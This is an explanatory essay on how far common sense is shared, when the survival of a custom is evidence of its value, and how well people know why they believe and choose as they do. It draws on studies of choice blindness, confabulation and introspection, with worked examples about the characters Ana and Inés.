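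This is excellent advice when the belief is that we have hands. But the Greeks at Darius's court could have given the same reply to anyone who argued for eating the dead, since they were surer that it was an outrage than they were of any clever premise. Moore's method equally protects beliefs we are right to be certain of and beliefs that feel certain only because of our upbringing. To tell them apart, we need something like Reid's tests, and the easiest of those to check is whether other people really share the belief.

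### How common is common sense?

In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, Whiting and Watts (2024) collected 4,407 claims that somebody had thought self-evident, or at least plausible enough to persuade others. Some came from people the researchers had asked for examples, and others from news articles, political campaign emails, books of aphorisms and databases of everyday knowledge. They then showed 2,046 people in the United States 50 claims each, picked at random, and asked them whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most other people would.

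Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, restate how to score a claim from these answers. If *d* is the share of people who agree with it, then

consensus = 2 × |*d* − 0.5|.

*Consensus* is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they all give the same answer. *Awareness* is the share who correctly guess what the majority thinks. The score is the square root of consensus × awareness.

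For the statement "an accountant is good at mathematics and logic", 89% agreed and all of them expected most others to agree. Consensus is therefore 2 × 0.39 = 0.78, awareness is 1, and the score is √0.78, or about 0.88. Only 12 of the 21 people who rated the aphorism "eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it, so its consensus is about 0.14 and its score could be at most 0.38, even if everyone had guessed the majority view.

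The formula multiplies the two quantities, so a claim scores high only if both are high. If everyone accepted a claim but thought that most others rejected it, an extreme case of pluralistic ignorance, it would score 0. A claim that everybody rejects can score as high as one that everybody accepts. The score measures how common a belief is and whether people know how common it is, but not whether it is well founded, so a popular mistake can score as high as a truth.

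Factual claims, such as that the Pope leads the Catholic Church, scored an average of 9.4 points out of 100 higher than opinions, such as "never go on trips with anyone you do not love". Nguyen and colleagues report that claims about the physical world also scored higher than claims about social life, and literal statements higher than figures of speech. Liu reports high scores for technology, natural science and geography, and low scores for philosophy, social science and religion. CSSLab notes that people consistently overestimated how many others would agree with religious statements, but their estimates for technical statements were almost perfectly calibrated.

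"People who never marry end up unhappy" is a claim about social life, and it is partly a matter of opinion because people disagree about what happiness is. People are most likely to be wrong when they assume that everyone shares claims of this kind. That assumption is safer for a claim like "wet stairs are slippery", which is a factual claim about the physical world.

The scores for single claims are rough because about 23 people rated each one, so chance could easily move the share who agreed by ten percentage points. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the raters into random halves, the two halves' scores correlated at only 0.60. Averages across thousands of claims are more reliable.

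### Why a group can share so little

Even if most people accept each claim in a set, few may accept all of them. Suppose that 90% of people accept each claim, that everybody expects this, and that accepting one claim makes a person no more or less likely to accept another. Each claim would score 0.89, but only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of people would accept ten of them, and only about 0.5% would accept fifty. In practice opinions cluster, so agreement falls more slowly as claims are added.

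Whiting and Watts looked for groups of people who gave the same answers to the same claims. Nobody had rated more than 50 claims, so the researchers trained a statistical model on the 102,300 ratings they had and used it to predict the roughly nine million they needed. They then took 50 claims with scores ranging from low to high. Liu reports that the largest group that agreed on a quarter of these claims contained about 8% of the people, and that almost nobody agreed on half. These figures are probably too high, because the model tended to overestimate agreement. CSSLab's *Commonsensicality* describes the general pattern, in which most groups of like-minded people are either small or agree on few claims.

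So Inés could be right that most people share nearly every opinion she finds obvious, and still be wrong that sensible people share them all. In the invented example, a typical person who judged forty such claims would be in the minority on four, and those four might well seem as obvious to that person as the other thirty-six. Watts, quoted in Knowledge at Wharton, says people often feel very strongly that something is common sense, yet very often disagree about what counts as common sense.

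Age, education and political leaning made little difference to how closely a person's views matched the majority's. People who were good at reading others' feelings had views closer to the majority's. But everyone in the sample lived in the United States, so the study can't show how much of their common sense would surprise people elsewhere.

### Everyday knowledge in five regions of India

Common sense may not be shared even within one country. In *Common to Whom*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people from five regions of India 611 questions about everyday life, such as what people usually give new parents or which games they play at harvest festivals. An answer counted as a region's answer if at least four of the five people from that region gave it.

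All five regions had an answer to 132 of the questions, and they gave the same answer to 52 of these (39.4%). For example, people in all five said that the law doesn't allow tinted car windows. But people in the south named jallikattu, a sport in which men try to hold on to a running bull, as a harvest festival activity, while people in central India named kite flying. The regions agreed on 22.6% of all the questions about traffic but only 1.8% of those about festivals and rituals. Lewis's account of convention would predict this difference, because drivers from different regions have to share roads, whereas regions can celebrate festivals differently without causing problems.

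However, five people is a very small sample for a region of India. Suppose that 80% of people everywhere gave the same answer to every question. The chance that at least four people in a group of five would give that answer is about 74%, so all five regions would have an answer to only 22% of the questions. This is almost exactly the share of the original questions for which all five had one. The missing answers are therefore weak evidence that people within a region disagree. The 80 questions on which every region had an answer but the answers differed are better evidence of regional variation, though Madhusudan and colleagues were strict about what counted as the same. They counted "silk" and "silk and cotton", for example, as different answers to a question about festive clothes.

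### What the feeling is worth as evidence

To treat "it's just common sense" as a sign of conditioning, we need to know how often well-founded beliefs produce it too. No study has counted, but invented numbers show what matters. Suppose that 70% of conditioned beliefs feel like common sense to the people who hold them. Suppose that 60% of well-founded beliefs, which their holders would drop if the reasons for them failed, also feel that way. If Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that one of her beliefs is conditioned, and then notices that it feels like common sense, the chance becomes

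(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 54%.

She has learned almost nothing. If the belief had *not* felt like common sense, the chance would have fallen only to about 43%.

There is some reason to think that conditioned beliefs feel obvious about as often as well-founded ones. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* discusses the finding that when people choose between two answers, their confidence tracks how many others would choose the same answer, rather than whether it is correct. Somebody who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia may feel as sure as somebody who knows Paris is the capital of France, because both answers come to mind easily for most people. On this evidence, feeling obvious is mainly a sign that a belief is popular with people of a similar background, and both conditioned and well-founded beliefs can be popular.

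Other signs could be more useful. The table gives invented rates for two of them.

| Sign | Share of conditioned beliefs | Share of well-founded beliefs | A 50% suspicion becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| It feels like common sense | 70% | 60% | 54% |
| People in other societies mostly believe something else | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| The holder is irritated when someone asks for reasons | 40% | 20% | 67% |

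If the three signs were independent within each kind of belief, finding all of them would raise the probability that a belief is conditioned to about 88%. The true figure is probably lower, because people are most easily irritated by questions about what they find obvious, so the signs are probably not independent.

Variation between societies is a good sign that a belief is conditioned. Wet stairs are slippery everywhere, but opinions about bachelors depend a great deal on where a person grew up. Variation can still mislead, because people in a desert and people in a swamp hold different beliefs about where to build a house, and both may be right. A well-founded belief can also be local because the evidence for it hasn't reached everyone, as with germ theory in the nineteenth century.

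Irritation at being questioned needs even more careful interpretation. In the 1960s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel told his students to ask their friends and relatives to explain ordinary remarks. When one woman mentioned that she'd had a flat tyre, the student asked what she meant. She was stunned for a moment and then turned hostile. Her belief about the tyre was well founded, and she was irritated because the question was silly. Inés's irritation is more telling when the question is fair, such as whether she has ever known a contented bachelor. But many people can't give their reasons even when they have good ones, and being unable to answer is irritating in itself.

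People rarely say it's common sense that wet stairs are slippery, because nobody argues about it. They tend to use the phrase after somebody has disagreed. Liu reports that the examples of common sense people give when asked directly differ systematically from the claims they call common sense to support an argument, and that the examples were more widely shared. So when someone uses the phrase to end an argument, it is probably a somewhat stronger warning sign than just feeling that a belief is common sense. It at least suggests that the belief is less common than the speaker thinks.

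### Practices that nobody can explain

Suppose neither Ana nor anyone in her family could give a reason for something they all did. A long line of writers would advise her to keep doing it. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), Edmund Burke defended what he called prejudice, meaning opinions that people hold without working them out for themselves. He thought that any one person's ability to reason was limited, and that people would do better to rely on what nations had learned over centuries. He also thought prejudice let people act virtuously at the moment of decision, without stopping to reason.

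The economist Friedrich Hayek suggested how customs could accumulate knowledge without anybody understanding it. Different groups follow different rules, often for no good reason. The groups whose rules happen to work prosper, grow and attract imitators, and their rules spread. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) and later books, Hayek concluded that a society's customs may contain more knowledge than any of its members has, so a reformer who keeps only the rules he can justify will discard some that people need.

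The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the best-known modern example in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter manioc, a root that many people in the Amazon live on, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, and leave the solids to stand for two more days before baking them. This takes about a quarter of a woman's day. Simply boiling the roots removes the bitter taste and prevents most immediate illness, so a woman who experimented by skipping steps would save hours and notice nothing wrong. But the remaining cyanide would slowly poison her family, who might not fall ill for years. The Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the seventeenth century without this method, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

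A Tukanoan cook's belief that she must let the manioc stand may well be conditioned, since she has no way to find out whether there is a reason for it, but it also keeps her children healthy. People who discarded every such belief would sometimes do themselves great harm.

In *The Thing* (1929), G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser person tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy it once he can explain what it was for. The story is an argument for examining customs, which is more modest advice than people who quote it often suppose. But it puts the burden of proof on the reformer, which can be unfair because some customs never had a purpose for him to discover.

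### Deferring to other people

The philosopher Neil Levy extends the defence from practices to beliefs. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), he argues that people who reject what experts have established, about the climate for example, are mostly not being irrational. They treat what trusted people think as evidence, which usually works better than trying to work everything out alone. Levy blames their false beliefs on a polluted information environment, in which unreliable sources look just like reliable ones.

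People seem to be somewhat selective about when they defer to others. In the experiment in *How Convincing Is a Crowd*, participants judged 60 claims on an imitation social media site after seeing what other users thought of them. Nearly everyone moved towards a consensus when there was one, and they moved further on claims that were more likely to have a true answer. That is sensible, since a crowd is a better guide to matters of fact, such as the height of a mountain, than to matters of judgment, such as whether the mountain is worth climbing.

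Müller (2024), in *Bad social norms rather than bad believers*, agrees with much of Levy's defence. On his account, people mostly follow their community's norms about whom to trust and how much evidence to ask for, and they go wrong when those norms are unreliable. Some norms reward members for accepting a false ideology, while others lead honestly curious people to the wrong authorities. Müller therefore blames groups more than individuals, but he thinks a person may be at fault if she keeps following unreliable norms when she has the ability and the opportunity to notice that they are unreliable.

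If Levy is right, Inés may have been reasonable to believe what her mother told her about bachelors. But that doesn't support the belief itself, since her mother may have had no way of finding out whether it was true.

### When survival is evidence of value

Harmful practices can last as long as useful ones. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for most of a thousand years, and it crippled many of them. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in 1996 that the practice persisted as a convention of the marriage market. No family could give it up alone without making its daughters unmarriageable, even if all of them would have preferred to stop together. Footbinding ended quickly once groups of families pledged neither to bind their daughters' feet nor to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in a 1992 mathematical model that people can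 keep almost any rule going, however bad it is for them, if they punish both those who break it and those who fail to punish.

Doctors willingly bled their patients for about two thousand years. Most patients recover from most illnesses anyway, so a doctor who bled all of his would see many apparent successes. To discover the harm, he would have had to compare them with similar patients he hadn't bled.

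A custom's age is evidence that it is useful only if people are more likely to abandon useless customs than useful ones. Suppose that in each generation a society has a 1% chance of dropping a useful custom and a 10% chance of dropping a useless one. After twenty generations, or about five hundred years, a useful custom has an 82% chance of having survived and a useless one has a 12% chance. If Ana first thought a custom was equally likely to be useful or useless, its survival should make her 87% confident that it is useful. But if fear of the neighbours' disapproval cuts the chance of dropping a useless custom to 2% per generation, 67% of useless customs survive, and her confidence should rise only to 55%.

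So the survival of a practice counts most in its favor when people can see its results and are free to abandon it, and when those who decide whether to continue it also suffer any harm it does. Foot-binding fails this test because parents made the decision and their daughters bore most of the pain. Where results are hard to see, competition between families or villages has to replace worse practices with better ones, and this can be very slow. Tradition gave the Tukanoans an effective way to process manioc, but in some African communities mothers have passed inadequate methods to their daughters for generations.

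Circumstances must also have stayed roughly the same. A rule that kept people alive in a village without doctors may be useless or harmful in a town with a hospital. When a practice has survived because it works, its survival supports the practice more than the explanation people give for it. Henrich found that Fijian women avoid certain fish during pregnancy, including sharks and moray eels, which can carry dangerous toxins. Some of the women said that eating shark would give the baby rough skin, which is false, though the taboo is probably good advice.

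"Poor man" may be a saying of this kind. When Inés was young, the village had no pensions or care homes, and someone who reached eighty without a wife, husband or children could be in real trouble. A saying that encouraged young people to marry might have spared some of them that. If that was its purpose, a pension and a good group of friends may now provide the same security. The saying would have been useful without being true, since people who never married could have been content for fifty years and needed someone to look after them only in the last five.

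But the belief could equally have survived for no reason. The aunts lose nothing by repeating it, and they have never had to find out how the bachelor next door felt about his life. If they were wrong, only he could have corrected them, and he wasn't at the table when they said it.

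## How well can people tell why they believe and want what they do?

If a friend asks Ana why she wants two hundred guests at her wedding, she will answer without hesitation, perhaps that she loves dancing or that a wedding is for the whole family. But if she is wrong about what influenced her, neither Christman's nor Colburn's test of autonomy is much use to her. Christman's depends on how a person feels about the way a want developed, and Colburn's depends on whether an influence would still explain her preference once she knew about it.

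People can say almost nothing about how some of their mental processes work. If you ask a man for his mother's maiden name, he remembers it at once, but if you ask how he found it, he can only say that it just came to him. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people also have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices and judgments. When asked to explain a choice, though, people usually give reasons they believe, rather than saying that it just came to them.

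### Four pairs of stockings

In their best-known study, a fake consumer survey in a shop, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance.

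The researchers found this effect by accident, after they failed to influence people with the smell of the clothes. They suggested that shoppers habitually look around before they commit, and so favour whatever they see last.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Learning related pairs raised the frequency of the answers they were meant to prompt, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

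People also said they had been influenced by things that had made no difference. Some students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby, and others read it without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The two groups found the scene equally moving, but 86% of those who had read the passage said it had made the scene more moving.

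The case most relevant to conventions is one Nisbett and Wilson took from Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had shown that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses are present. Latané and Darley asked their participants in every way they could think of, tactfully and bluntly, whether the other people had affected what they did, and the participants persistently said no. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some may have been ashamed to admit being influenced.

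### Where the explanations come from

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own choices much as they would explain a stranger's, by asking what would plausibly cause such a choice. If someone says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he may only have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, and then checked that nobody he disliked was there.

To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows gave women a long file on someone applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. They varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers judged her and then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other women, the observers, never saw the file and only said how they thought each detail would affect such a judgment.

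The table shows how closely the readers' reports matched both the real effects of the details and the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no match.

| Judgment of the applicant | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How sympathetic she would be to clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
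| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the readers and the observers were right about what had influenced the readers' judgments of intelligence, and the observers' guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. Most people know that good grades make a person seem intelligent. On the other three judgments the readers were mostly wrong, and the observers made nearly the same mistakes. Both groups seem to have used the same general ideas about people, and having made the judgments seems to have given the readers no advantage.

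Nisbett and Wilson noted that a culture supplies many of these ideas. If they are right, Ana may have absorbed her explanation of her wish from her culture, just as she may have absorbed the wish. People around her say that "a wedding is for the whole family," and she might give that as her reason even if it wasn't the real one.

### What the stockings don't show

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were often wrong themselves about which details would have an effect. Some shoppers may have suspected the truth about the stockings and denied it to avoid looking silly. A detail can also tip a decision without being the main reason for it, so participants who said something else had mattered more may have been correct.

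Denying the effect of position was also less of a mistake than it sounds. Suppose 40% of people chose the pair on the right, 10% the pair on the left, and 25% each of the two middle pairs. Without any effect of position, about 25% would have chosen each pair. So position may have changed the choice of as few as 15 of every 40 people who chose the right-hand pair, and the other 25 could truthfully say it hadn't affected them. They would still have been wrong that their pair was better made.

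Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that participants in such experiments lack the information they would need to answer correctly. The researchers learned what the coffee stain did by comparing women who read about it with women who didn't, but each woman saw only one version of the file and couldn't make that comparison. The averages also don't show how individuals reacted. If the stain made some readers like the applicant less and others like the applicant more, the average effect might be close to zero even though every reader knew exactly how she had reacted.

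*Telling Just What We Know* (*Philosophy*, 2025) argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with the causes of that process. A shopper may be aware of comparing two pairs of stockings and finding the second a little softer, yet not know that she tends to favour whatever she touches last. On this view, the stockings study is not evidence about whether introspection is trustworthy, because the shoppers were wrong about something introspection was never supposed to reveal. This defence of introspection is reasonable, but it doesn't help Ana much, because she already knows what goes through her mind when she pictures the hall and wants to know what caused it.

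These studies also don't show that trivial influences control most of what people think. Knobe (2025), in *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, recalls that researchers once commonly saw people's judgments as radically unstable and easily swayed by factors they barely noticed. As his title suggests, the evidence for part of that view has not held up. Nisbett and Wilson had little evidence about how people form lasting convictions, and small effects in a shop are a poor guide to that.

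### Reasons for a choice one never made

Psychologists call it *confabulation* when someone sincerely gives a reason that did not cause her choice or belief. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, give the example of Anna, who chooses chocolate ice cream because her sister did but, without realising this, says she chose it because chocolate is her favourite flavour.

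Outside an experiment, it is usually hard to prove that a reason is false, since chocolate might really be Anna's favourite. In the early 2000s, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden got round this problem by asking people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed each of 120 participants fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of cases. In many of the others, they gave reasons without hesitation, such as "I chose her because she had dark hair".

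Failing to notice such a switch is called *choice blindness*. In a later study with jam, most people missed the switch even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. But few people have settled opinions about strangers' faces, and taste in jam isn't central to anyone's identity.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the trick on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and gave them a two-page questionnaire on a clipboard. It worked like this:

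1. The participant rated twelve statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One of them was that governments ought to be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.
2. Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. Underneath it, the page had the same statements with the opposite meaning.
3. When the participant folded the first page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off.
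4. The experimenter asked the participant to turn back to the first page, read three of the statements aloud and explain the ratings. The ratings were where the participant had put them, but two of the three statements now meant the opposite.
5. The experimenter checked the answer by asking, for instance, "So you do agree that…?"

The reversal made someone who had strongly agreed that mass surveillance should be forbidden appear to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, usually by saying they must have misread the question, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. That figure is higher than the share of reversals accepted because most participants saw two.

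Many participants argued for the reversed answer as well as accepting it. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and judged which side each person was on. Counting only unanimous judgments, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own opinion at least once. Even when participants had felt strongly enough to choose 1 or 9, they missed almost a third of the reversals. Those who said they held strong moral views in general were no better at noticing.

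Participants had some reason to accept a reversed answer. One who half remembered disagreeing had to weigh that memory against a page marked in her own hand, and such pages are nearly always right. People also sometimes misread a "not". Trust in the page explains why participants accepted the rating, but not how they could argue for it so fluently. Hall told Scientific American that the study showed how open and flexible people can be, and that he didn't think it had exposed or fooled anyone. Most of the statements concerned questions with good arguments on both sides, and someone who had heard both sides could repeat the arguments for either.

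### Opinions that stayed reversed

In the park, the researchers explained the trick straight afterwards, but Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* describes an experiment they ran twice at Lund University, with 140 and then 232 participants. Participants used a tablet to give their opinions on current Swedish issues, such as whether the state should take over the running of schools from local councils. They marked each answer on a line from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). The tablet then displayed four of the answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only read out their position, while the rest also explained it. Everyone rated the same issues again a few minutes later and after a week.

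Participants accepted about half of the reversed answers. The table shows how often their later ratings were on the opposite side of the line from their original opinion.

| What happened to the answer | Minutes later (first / second experiment) | A week later (first / second experiment) |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet reversed it and the participant accepted it | 73% / 67% | 41% / 47% |
| The tablet reversed it and the participant corrected it | 10% / 6% | 10% / 8% |
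| The tablet left it alone | 11% / 13% | 12% / 17% |

The first row overstates the trick's effect. People were more likely to accept a reversal when they were less sure of their opinion, and they might have switched sides anyway. A fairer comparison is between all the answers the tablet reversed and all those it left alone, since it reversed answers at random. By that measure, the trick moved opinions by about 12 or 13 points out of 100 within minutes, and by about 5 to 7 points after a week. These effects are much smaller, but a week is a long time for a false report to influence an opinion.

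Strandberg and colleagues also found that among people who accepted a reversal, those who had to give reasons for it moved about ten points further, and concluded that people partly persuade themselves by arguing. This is plausible, but the evidence is a little weaker than it looks. People who had to give reasons also corrected somewhat more reversals, so those who still accepted them may have differed from the people who accepted reversals without giving reasons. Across all the reversed answers, giving reasons made no significant difference.

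People who did well on a short test of puzzles with tempting wrong answers were better protected, but taking an interest in politics made no difference. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

Religious beliefs can move in the same way. In *I once was blind*, McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025) ran three studies in which they reversed people's answers to questions such as whether there is life after death and whether religion is a force for good. Many participants endorsed and justified the reversed answers. Their religious attitudes then moved toward those answers by more than one standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of that size takes the average person past about 84% of people whose answers weren't changed. Religious participants were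 no less likely than atheists to notice the change, so people who have thought themselves out of religion don't know their own minds any better, at least by this test.

Something similar might happen at Ana's family dinners. Suppose she tells her aunts, to please them, that she has always dreamed of a big wedding, and they ask her why. She finds good reasons, and a year later she may believe them. But Ana would know at first that she was pretending, while the participants believed the answers were their own. Olson, Artenie and colleagues note that it remains unclear how choice blindness changes attitudes, and they designed a study to test whether the deception is necessary.

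### Did they get it wrong, or change their minds?

Choice blindness is usually taken to show that people can be wrong about what they prefer. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett call this reading *choice error* and propose an alternative, *choice change*. Suppose a participant first says that surveillance ought to be forbidden, then sees a page on which she seems to have said the opposite, and defends it. On the choice-change reading, she may have changed her mind at that point. Her reasons fit the opinion she now has, and she is right about what that opinion is, but she doesn't know that it is new or that the page produced it.

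They give two main arguments. The first is that if somebody sincerely says she prefers one thing and can explain why, we should believe her unless we have good grounds not to, and her having said something else five minutes ago is not enough. The second is that the new preferences last. When people saw the same pairs of faces again in a study by Johansson and his colleagues, they tended to choose the face they had defended rather than the one they had originally picked. The Lund experiments, in which many opinions were still reversed a week later, are also consistent with this.

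But more than half of the reversals that people accepted had disappeared by then. Either these people changed their minds twice, or they had kept their old opinion all along and briefly misreported it. Participants also made false claims about their past choices. "I chose her because she had dark hair" is false even if the speaker has come to prefer dark hair, because the speaker chose the other woman. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett claim only that choice change is the better interpretation of some cases. That seems right, and those cases probably include moral and political opinions.

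An older experiment, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, supports the idea that people don't notice such changes. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell got students to write essays against their own views, while letting them feel they had freely chosen to. This usually shifts people's opinions towards the essay's position, and it did here. When the researchers then asked the students what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had always held their current view.

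If choice error is common, Ana may not want the large wedding she says she wants. If choice change is common, she does want it, but "I've always wanted this" is very weak evidence of where the wish came from.

### Verdicts that outlast their reasons

In the choice-blindness studies, people gave up an opinion and found reasons for the opposite one. In a well-known study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, people seem to do the reverse and keep an opinion after losing their reasons. They hear a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once while travelling abroad. The siblings use contraception, and the story makes clear that no harm comes of it. Most people say that this was wrong. If they argue that a child might have had birth defects, or that the siblings might have been hurt, the interviewer reminds them that the story rules out both.

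According to Stanley et al. (2019), 20% of the participants in the original study said at the start that what Julie and Mark did was OK, and only 32% said so after failing to justify the opposite view. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*, which means insisting that something is wrong while admitting that one can't say why. Researchers have reported similar results for other taboos, such as eating a pet dog. Haidt took these results as evidence that people reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. He and Fredrik Björklund later reported that a distracting task made people dumbfounded more often but didn't change their verdicts, as one would expect if the verdicts didn't depend on reasoning.

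Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that the participants had reasons the interviewers didn't credit. Many didn't believe the story's claim that sleeping together did Julie and her brother Mark no harm, which readers who know something about families may find very unlikely. Others held that incest is wrong whether or not it hurts anyone. After the researchers excluded everyone with a reason of either kind, 14 people remained, and only three of them disapproved of what Julie and Mark did.

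This reply is convincing about the interviews. A person can also reasonably object to a risk that turned out well. Someone who drives home drunk and hits nobody has still done something wrong, and it would be odd to call her critics dumbfounded because they can't point to a victim. But although the reply shows that people had reasons, it doesn't show that those reasons produced their verdict. A reader who is already sure that what the siblings did was wrong may doubt, for that reason, that they were unharmed.

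If quick moral feelings produce people's verdicts, as Haidt thinks, then the reversed statements should have *felt* wrong, as Hall and colleagues point out, yet many people in the park missed the reversals. Perhaps the kind of question matters. Almost everyone learns early and thoroughly that incest is wrong and hardly ever hears a case for it, whereas people hear arguments for and against surveillance. If so, people confabulate most easily when their culture supplies arguments on both sides, and they are most likely to be unable to give reasons for a belief that nobody around them has ever disputed.

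### When people get it right

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about a different kind of self-knowledge. Its findings contrast with the evidence so far, which might suggest that Ana's reasons are worthless. The paper's five studies looked at choices in which people compare options, such as homes to rent, on several features. They involved 1,144 people in the United States, some of whom made choices while others tried to work out how those people had made them.

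In the simplest model of such a choice, a person gives each feature a *weight*, according to how much it matters to her, multiplies it by how well the home does on that feature, and adds up the results:

value = (weight of size × size) + (weight of kitchen × kitchen) + …

Suppose a woman choosing between two homes gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. A is worth 0.375 + 0.04 = 0.415 and B is worth 0.225 + 0.18 = 0.405, so she narrowly prefers A. But many people use a shortcut, such as counting both features equally. A would then score 0.7 and B 1.2, and she would take B. Other shortcuts are to look at only one feature, or to note which home is better on each feature and ignore by how much.

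Each participant made 100 choices between two homes, or between two films, described by nine features. The homes were imaginary, but those who chose films had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. The researchers used a computer model to find which weights and method best fitted each person's choices, then compared the results with what the person said.

People knew their own weights well. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of those choosing homes used a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without such people. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three of them guessed as high as 0.80.

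People knew less about their method. Between 35% and 47% described it fully correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The experts' prediction of 36% was about right for homes.

Nisbett and Wilson had argued that a report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Researchers had already found that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could say roughly how they weighed different kinds of information, but Nisbett and Wilson replied that these professionals might only be repeating what their training had taught them. The choosers in the study by Morris and colleagues met the stricter standard. The researchers showed each observer all of one person's choices and paid the observer according to how accurately he or she described how that person had chosen. The choosers earned nothing extra for accuracy but still did better, with correlations higher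 than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films.

Choosers beat observers in the study by Morris and colleagues, but in Nisbett and Bellows's study, the women who read the job application did no better than women who hadn't. One likely reason is that Morris and colleagues measured each person separately, over 100 choices. Nisbett and Bellows compared group averages, which remove whatever is peculiar to an individual, and that is what she might know and an observer wouldn't. The questions Morris and colleagues asked were also easier. Size and kitchen quality were on the screen, and the researchers had told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, whereas nobody looking at stockings was thinking about left and right.

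Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits the researchers measured explained the differences. People who described themselves as reflective and insightful were no more accurate than anyone else, so Ana can't rely on the feeling that she knows herself well.

### Knowing a weight and knowing where it came from

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. Morris and colleagues asked how much each feature mattered to a person, not why it mattered. Someone may know exactly how much she wants to avoid a small kitchen and have no idea whether she got this preference from her mother, a magazine or a miserable year in a student flat. The computer model couldn't identify the source either, because it inferred the weights from her choices, and a weight would produce the same choices wherever it came from.

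Suppose two women both give their parents' approval a weight of 0.6 when planning a wedding. One grew up with parents who were pleased by almost anything she did, and she likes to please them in return. The other learned at six that her mother would stop speaking to her for days if she misbehaved. Both could report 0.6 and get a perfect score. Ana may likewise know roughly how much her parents' approval matters to her without knowing why.

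The Lund experiments come closer to testing whether people know where an attitude came from, because the researchers knew the answer. Participants who still held a reversed opinion after a week didn't know that it came at least partly from a tablet that had misreported their answers. That was one small influence seven days earlier, whereas Ana's upbringing lasted for years and began before she can remember. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become less accurate and more stereotyped over time, as people forget what influenced them and substitute the usual explanation.

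Morris and colleagues suggest a more direct test of this. Subtle visual cues can change how people weigh features, so researchers could show someone such a cue and see whether she can report how her weights changed. Even if she noticed that kitchens had begun to matter more to her, she might not realise that a picture on the screen was responsible.

Knowing her weights can still help Ana find out whether her preference is conditional. In the earlier example, she valued a large wedding at 1 and a small one at 3 minus 4 times the share of relatives she expected to disapprove. If she knows those numbers even roughly, she can tell how much her choice depends on her relatives without knowing where the 4 came from.

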